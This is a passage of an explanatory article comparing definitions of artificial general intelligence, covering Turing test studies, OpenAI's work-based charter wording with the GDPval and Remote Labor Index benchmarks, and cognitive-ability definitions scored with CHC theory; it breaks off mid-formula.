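# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the threshold of human-level intelligence

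## Where the term came from and what a definition has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do only specific tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several large companies have made AGI their stated goal, but they have not agreed on how wide the range of tasks must be, how well a system must do them, or which people it has to match.

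The same system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written just after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI, Musser (2026) observed that AI met some older definitions several years ago, while current systems still lack faculties that other definitions require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of that year could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks that today's much stronger models still don't qualify. He told Musser that they have to take in the entire internet, whereas a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. More test results would probably not settle the disagreement,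 because the two sides use different criteria.

### Turing's test and its recent result

The problem of definition is older than the term. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game, partly because thinking is so hard to define, according to *Understanding Is a Process*, an article on testing machines for understanding. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at once, and each tries to pass for the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that someone who cannot tell the two apart has no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He also thought the game was broad, because the interrogator can bring up almost anything that people do and can write about. He expected a machine to pass by 2000.

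In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a simplified version of the Turing test in which the interrogator talked to one witness at a time. After five minutes of conversation, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. This version is probably easier for a machine to pass, because the interrogator can't compare it with a real person side by side and can mistakenly judge every witness to be human.

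Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to the game with two witnesses. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as human witness. Two of the language models played under two different prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. A minimal prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. A "persona" prompt also instructed it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a follow-up with 205 new participants, every conversation lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired.

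| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | not tested |

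A machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than chance, which is 50%. Careless interrogators who guessed at random would pass every machine, so the test included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified ELIZA far more often than chance, so they could tell a person from a machine when the difference was large enough.

The models with a persona passed, and GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it played against, but the result did little to settle the question of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona. It was the same model both times, so its score doubled without its abilities doubling. Jones and Bergen resist the conclusion that the models won by simple tricks. They argue that a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets to pass, and they doubt that slang alone would be enough. That is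 a fair reply to the charge of trickery, but it is weaker evidence that the game measures intelligence.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tried questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style of writing and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts rested on a witness *not* knowing something, which means that a machine can give itself away by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's picture of a human. The philosopher John Searle raised an older objection that applies whatever the win rate. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research comparing brains with artificial neural networks, reports his point that an observer in a Turing test sees behaviour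 but does not measure understanding or consciousness. Fifteen minutes of chat is also a small sample for anyone who wants to know how much of human work a machine can do.

### "Strong AI" and "human-level AI"

Before "AGI" caught on, there were two main phrases for the larger goal, and both had problems. One was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used to mean roughly what people now mean by AGI. But philosophers, following Searle, already used it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. A person can reject that thesis and still expect machines to do everything people do.

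A definition of "human-level AI" has to specify which human activities set the level. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The same article describes the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's home and make coffee. Most current definitions limit AGI to cognitive tasks, which excludes greasing a car, fighting and making coffee because they require a body.

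### One term, coined twice

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud argued that self-copying factories and automated military production would destabilise any confrontation between roughly equal powers. He used the term for software that could run such a system without people. The software had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

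*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". Without them, the definition reads like a general description of machine ability, but Gubrud was interested in replacing people at particular work, such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. He added that the systems need not be modelled on the brain, be "conscious", or have any competence their work does not require. OpenAI's charter later took a similar approach, using "most economically valuable work" as its test, but it does not mention military work.

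The term reached AI researchers by another route. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and is now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the phrase but found it better than the alternatives. He disliked "strong AI" because it clashed with Searle's usage and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly disparaging of existing systems such as Deep Blue, which played chess well. The new phrase also recalled the "g factor" of general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

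Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" for the email and 2005 for the book, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

The book's definition looks quite unlike Gubrud's. It requires an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and to be able to solve complex problems of many kinds in many settings and learn to deal with problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The definition does not mention human beings, so an independent learner that was worse than most people at most things might satisfy it. Gubrud would have called a system AGI if it could manage a factory and plan a campaign, but it would not meet the book's definition if it had no grasp of its own workings and acted only on orders.

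### Performance, generality, superintelligence and consciousness

Much of the confusion comes from treating performance and generality as one property, when they vary separately. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at a stated level of performance. In conversation with Musser, Agüera y Arcas contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, with the first large language models (systems that train on text by predicting the next word), which were barely articulate but could be given almost any task that fits into words.

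He concludes from this that AGI arrived with language models. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and a model that has both can take on open-ended requests. People can lose their speech through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, which is an obvious objection to tying general intelligence to language. He answers that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Even if he is right, his argument shows that the models are general, but not how well they perform. Anyone who thinks AGI must also be *good* at the tasks can accept the whole argument and still say that the early models were not AGI. For this reason, Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI grade systems on both generality and performance.

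A definition of AGI has to specify what it means by generality. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, count eight notions of it in the machine-learning literature. Some researchers mean the variety of tasks a system can do, and others the variety of data it can handle. Early language models accepted a huge variety of requests but were narrow by the standard of data, because they took in and produced only text. Other notions concern whether a system can already do many set tasks, whether training could equip it for any task, or whether it can handle material that was absent from its training. Goertzel doubts that any real system will ever be totally general, so a definition also has to specify how much generality it requires.

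Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to it because they saw no reason why intelligence should stop at the human level, which Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point". They still distinguished AGI from superintelligence, but many later writers have not. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as one thing and defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in all relevant domains. A reader who starts from that definition will take a claim to have built AGI to mean a system far beyond any living expert, when the speaker may have meant one on a par with an ordinary adult.

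Human-level and superhuman intelligence are hard to separate. Gubrud pointed out that a machine with merely human reasoning would work without tiring, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would therefore probably surpass human capability. He also expected real systems to develop in uneven and unfamiliar ways and to bypass human equivalence altogether. If so, there may never be a moment when a system matches people across the board, and the threshold will depend on the definition used.

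Consciousness is another separate matter. Agüera y Arcas says that some people who ask about AGI really want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud explicitly excluded the question, and Burnell and colleagues consider only what a system can accomplish. The closest the early definitions come to consciousness is the 2007 book's "self-understanding", but even that can be read as a testable ability, such as a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and recognize its weaknesses.

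### The parts of a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a current "illusion of consensus" in which people use the same term and assume they share a goal. One way to dispel the illusion is to examine what each definition specifies. A definition has to specify six things.

- What is counted: the tasks or abilities on which the system has to perform, which could be paid jobs, mental faculties such as memory and attention, or speed in picking up new skills.
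- Which people are the comparison: all adults, adults with a certain schooling, or skilled practitioners of each task.
- The pass mark: how high the system has to come among those people, for instance above the median or in the top hundredth.
- The combining rule: how scores on many abilities become one verdict.
- The conditions: what tools, how much time and how much human help the system may have, given that Burnell and colleagues liken crediting a model with its added software to calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.
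- Who judges: the developer, an outside auditor, a panel of experts or members of the public.

The early proposals specify few of these. The Turing test specifies the most, mainly because anyone who runs it has to make the choices. Turing suggested five minutes of questioning but didn't say who the participants should be, so Jones and Bergen had to decide that themselves.

| | Turing test, as Jones and Bergen ran it | Gubrud, 1997 | Goertzel and Pennachin's book, 2007 |
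|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Whatever the interrogator brings up | Industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Varied complex problems, including new ones |
| Which people | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Whoever would otherwise do the work | None |
| Pass mark | Interrogators do no better than chance | Able to replace the human | "Reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control |
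| Combining rule | One verdict per game, then a win rate | "Essentially any" phase of operations | None |
| Conditions | Text only, 5 or 15 minutes, written prompt | None | Must control itself |
| Who judges | Lay interrogators | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The rule for combining scores is the easiest part of a definition to overlook, yet changing it alone can change whether a system meets the definition. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system with a sample of people on each. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on nine of them and the 20th on the tenth. It is far above the median person if judged by its average of 87.5, but far below if judged by its weakest score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage, which is a reason to use the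 weakest score. An employer whose work never requires the tenth faculty would have good reason to use the average.

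## Definitions based on economically valuable work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed defining human-level AI by the work it can do, whichever faculties that takes. He suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs have to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*). Progress towards human-level AI would then be the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

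Nilsson's test is harder than most earlier ones. The Foresight Institute's article treats the coffee test as a special case of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks it as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Separate machines for each job might pass Nilsson's test on paper, but he argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

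### The wording of OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns what the systems get done and doesn't mention intelligence, although The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) explained it at the time as a plan to make machines smarter than people. Almost every word of the definition is open to interpretation.

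The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition excludes tools that only help a person work faster. OpenAI does not specify how much supervision a system can have and still qualify. People also work under supervision, and a junior lawyer whose drafts are always checked by a partner is not highly autonomous.

"Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialised programs, one for each occupation, might qualify together. Nilsson would have objected to that.

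"Outperform" is stricter than "match". In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition they describe as similar to the charter's, but they require work only "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough. It is also unclear whether a machine has to outperform people on quality, speed or cost. Many customers, for example, would accept a slightly worse translation at a hundredth of the price.

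"Humans" presumably means people who do the job in question, because an average adult would do most skilled jobs badly. That still leaves open whether the comparison is with a new recruit or a veteran.

"Economically valuable" suggests work that people pay for. That includes looking after a stranger's children for a wage, but probably not doing the same work for one's own children.

Neither OpenAI's charter nor Nilsson's test makes an exception for physical work. Under a literal reading, a system without a body would have to do well enough at office work to make up for every cook, nurse and electrician it could not replace. People who would exclude physical work usually argue that AGI is about cognition, since a person who cannot move is no less intelligent and building a good robot hand is a separate engineering problem. But OpenAI defines AGI by work, and a definition chosen for its relevance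 to society becomes much less relevant if it omits a large part of what people do for a living. Physical and cognitive work are also hard to separate within a job. A nurse, for example, lifts patients, reads charts and decides when to call a doctor. Both readings are defensible, but a claim that a system meets the charter's definition means little unless the person making it states whether physical work counts.

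### What "most" counts

"Most" means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people all work the same hours, and a machine does some of their tasks better than they do.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Kinds of task the machine does better | Share of working hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 40 | $15 | 3 of 10 | 10% |
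| Builders | 20 | $25 | 3 of 10 | 10% |
| Clerks | 15 | $20 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Analysts | 25 | $60 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The machine does better than people at 24 of the 40 kinds of task. It can fully replace only the 15 clerks, because every other worker has some tasks that it does worse. Multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the share of their time that the machine could take over gives 4 + 2 + 15 + 20 = 41 of every 100 hours worked. Multiplying each of those four figures by the occupation's hourly wage gives $1,610 of the $2,900 that all workers together earn in an hour.

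| What "most" counts | All work | Clerks and analysts only |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 60%: AGI | 90%: AGI |
| Whole jobs, by number of workers | 15%: not AGI | 38%: not AGI |
| Hours | 41%: not AGI | 88%: AGI |
| Wages | 56%: AGI | 83%: AGI |

Every cell describes the same machine. It passes when work is measured by wages and fails when work is measured by hours, because it does the analysts' high-paid work well and the carers' low-paid work badly. Excluding physical occupations changes the hours result to a pass but leaves the other three results the same. Counting whole jobs is the strictest measure, because a person is still needed in a job if there is one task the machine can't do.

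The result also depends on when the list of work was made. Suppose employers give the machine all the work it does better than people, and the displaced people find new work that it does worse. The machine still outperforms people for 41% of the hours on the old list, but for none of the hours on a new list limited to what people now do for pay, even though it has lost no ability. If the list is kept up to date, a machine could take over work for decades without ever outperforming people on "most" of the work listed.

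A change in prices can have a similar effect even if the list stays the same. If competition cuts the price of the machine's work to a tenth, the value of that work falls from $1,610 to $161 an hour, while the value of the rest stays at $1,290. The machine's share of the total value drops from 56% to 11%.

Freezing the list avoids this, but machines could then take over much of the listed work without being generally intelligent. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machinery that nobody calls AGI has since taken over much of that work. The work on today's list is changing too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, research with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

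### GDPval

OpenAI's own attempt to measure valuable work is *GDPval*, a benchmark of office tasks named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages within them. They had GPT-4o classify every task in the US Department of Labor's description of an occupation as digital or not. An occupation was eligible if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for importance and frequency. They ended up with 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data, and workers in those 44 earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

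Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each of the 1,320 tasks consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

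Other experts in the same occupation receive the request and two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a person, and rank them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the blinding was imperfect, since xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

At launch, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the best score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. That looks like "most", at least for this kind of work, but the charter's standard is "outperform", and the 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. A cheaper setting of the same model reached 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties,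 so it outperformed the experts in exactly half of the comparisons.

More recent scores are harder to use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 points, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In an earlier edition, according to Brand and Burnham, an AI judge compared models' work only with that of other models, never with a human's. The points therefore rank the models but can't show whether any of them outperforms people. OpenAI left a GDPval score out of the launch materials for its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, which found the omission odd for a launch at which OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era".

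GDPval also shows how much "highly autonomous" matters, because most of the time saved by using AI disappears when a person has to check everything. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average public task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But checking the result took an expert 109 minutes, and GPT-5's work was good enough only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the expected time is 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes, plus a few for the model. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. This estimate somewhat understates the gain, because it leaves out the time someone would spend checking a human's work, and GPT-5 is an old model by now.

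### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. Several rounds of filtering left 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the product a professional delivered. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

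Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders, partly because most early attempts were so bad. Some files would not open, and other failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

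The best system at launch, the agent Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects made up only 1.2% of the total price ($1,720 of $143,991), so in real data too, a system's score depends on whether it is measured by jobs or by money. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. On the current Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 is first at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra is second at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240.

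Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The developers told Brand and Burnham that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts until they improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The models have certainly improved, but nobody has published how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the harness, the software around them.

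Human judges remain important for this kind of evaluation. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, tuned to agree with human evaluators on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured block. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

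### Why the two benchmarks diverge

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. These scores give very different impressions of how close AI was to the charter's threshold.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the benchmark | Mostly past projects by freelancers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
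| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Question for the judge | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the length of the projects and partly to current models' weakness in anything beyond text. The second explanation looks better supported. On GDPval, success fell as tasks got longer, but on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones, such as coding, in minutes.

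The developers' choice of work widened the gap. GDPval leans towards research and writing, which language models do best. The RLI includes only projects that evaluators can inspect in a web viewer, so it leans towards visual work and excludes back-end programming, where the models are strong. The agents' tools also widened the gap. Popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that the agents used, so they had to use free substitutes.

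Showing that a machine outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work would require a weighted sample of all work, including physical work if it counts, and nobody has built one. Scores of 74% on selected office tasks and 4% on selected freelance projects can both be accurate, but neither is an estimate of the share of all valuable work that a machine does better than people, because neither set of tasks is a fair sample of the economy.

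### Suleyman's money test

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a test with a single goal instead of a list of tasks. An AI would start with $100,000 and have to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to find a product that people want, design it, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange delivery and run the advertising. A person could approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign contracts, but the AI would do the rest. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it somewhat short of AGI.

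The proposal covers months of work with other people, including changing the plan when a supplier fails to deliver, which both benchmarks leave out. It also needs no judge, because customers decide the outcome. But the balance after a few months is a noisy measure of capability. One run could succeed through a lucky choice of product, and a capable system could fail because a competitor got there first. A fair version would need many runs and a comparison group of people given the same money, most of whom would surely not increase it tenfold. It would also need rules on how the money is made, because fraud can be profitable and a narrow trading program might also succeed unless the rules limited it to retail. If many people ran the same successful AI on the same platform, they would compete away each other's profits, so the test would get harder as the technology spread.

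OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

### Arguments about the approach

Defining AGI by work is attractive mainly because the results of work can be inspected. A client can check a floor plan, for example, without a theory of reasoning. Sarma and colleagues prefer this kind of definition because it emphasises measurable performance. Many people also want to know whether AGI will do their jobs, and a definition based on work addresses that question.

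Narrow products also earn money, which weakens the link between economic value and general intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues discuss the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people retrained, but the calculator couldn't do their new jobs because it had no general skills. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different because a system that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have much the same general skills as people, and could learn new jobs as they appeared. Overfitting means getting good at a particular test but not at the kind of work it samples. The argument seems right for a system that can do all remote work, but it is weaker for one that does just over half of it. A system could do "most" valuable work, as the charter requires, and still be useless at nearly half of it. That half might include all the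 work that requires learning something new.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise the charter as an example of a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives or luck and not because of its scientific or social merit. Economic value is convenient for companies that sell AI, and it reduces complicated questions about the purpose of research to a single measure. Supporters can answer that the definition can serve as a threshold without being a goal. An official can want to know when machines outperform people at paid work without thinking that only paid work matters. This is a good defence of the RAND report, which uses the definition to organise forecasts. It helps OpenAI less, because the company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone and its charter commits it to trying to build AGI itself.

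Jobs also include work that these one-off tasks leave out. GDPval provides all the necessary context in the request and excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The RLI excludes tutoring and project management, among other things, because they need a client or a team. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out what was wanted and where to find it. Their graders also rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. The risk of such failures might be reason enough for an employer to keep a person in the job, even if the model did better on average.

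The benchmarks' developers accept most of this. Mazeika and colleagues write that a system with a perfect score might do worse than people at work their benchmark leaves out, and Patwardhan and colleagues plan more interactive tasks. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring systems to change jobs before replacing them, as has happened in programming. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. On that view, a machine could outperform people at most tasks while people still held most jobs, as in the invented economy above.

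The remaining difficulty is that adoption can lag behind ability. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity, so an observer who waits for machines to do most paid work could recognise AGI long after it became possible. Patwardhan and colleagues give this as a reason to test ability directly instead of waiting for it to appear in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Expert surveys also make this distinction, and respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, decades before the full automation of labour. The charter's word "outperform" fits ability better than use. But a test of ability has to take place outside the workplace, after somebody has chosen the task, collected the files and written clear instructions, and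 in many jobs this preparation is a good part of the work.

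## Definitions based on tests of human cognitive abilities

A definition of AGI can also start from human mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Psychologists have tested these abilities for more than a century, so AI researchers can borrow a list of abilities and many of the tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a definition of this kind and scored two models against it. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for comparing AI systems with people, but no scores.

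### Factor analysis and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Nearly all major IQ tests of the past three decades follow the theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025). It has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern or linking a name to a face. The middle level contains a smaller number of broad abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*.

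Psychologists derived these levels with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables behind many test scores. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people take two verbal tests, on vocabulary and history, and two spatial tests, on mentally rotating shapes and folding paper. Scores on two tests have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Here the two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, and so do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.32.

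Two hidden variables, or factors, can account for these numbers. Assume all scores are on a standard scale, and a person's score on a verbal test is 0.8 times their level on the first factor plus something particular to that test. The spatial tests depend on the second factor in the same way. Two tests of the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a verbal test and a spatial test to correlate at 0.32, the factors must correlate at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The calculation only groups the tests, and a researcher then names the factors, probably "verbal ability" and "spatial ability".

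When a larger set of tests yields more factors, the researcher can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. People who score high on one broad ability tend to score high on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *g* is the factor that accounts for it.

Factor analysis describes differences between people. If everyone got full marks on a test, the scores would not correlate with anything, so they could not help identify a factor, however much intelligence the test required. The method can therefore overlook abilities that nearly all people share, which matters when the test-taker is a machine that may lack them.

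### The 2025 definition and its scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They describe this as human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI, which could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their definition of AGI excludes physical skills.

The definition lists ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Each ability has several parts worth between one and six points. For working memory, one task is to put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order. For reasoning, the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each choice was right. For long-term memory storage, a user might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday.

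Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks with examples, and usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Anyone can grade a system on the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This approach should keep the definition useful after models have mastered today's datasets, but two careful graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

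| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images, sound, combining the two |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
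| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All four parts, especially visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and sums |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points were for processing images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do.

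GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning that its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. It gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The table understates this unevenness because it caps each ability at ten points, so a model that knows far more than any person gets no extra credit.

Nobody seems to have published a full score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score dates from 2025 and probably understates what current models can do.

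### Averages, weakest scores and weights

Adding up the points gives the same result as averaging the ten abilities, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, allows much less compensation, and using only the lowest score allows none. The effect of one extra point on the overall result differs greatly between these methods.

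| Combining rule | GPT-5's published scores | Memory storage raised from 0 to 1 | General knowledge raised from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Weakest score | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When the memory storage score rises from 0 to 1, the ten scores multiply to 7,257,600, and their geometric mean, the tenth root of that product, rises from 0 to about 4.85 out of 10. The arithmetic mean rises by only 0.1. Neither change is believable, because a system that has just begun to form lasting memories has probably improved by more than one hundredth of the scale, but by nowhere near half of it.

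Fourati proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

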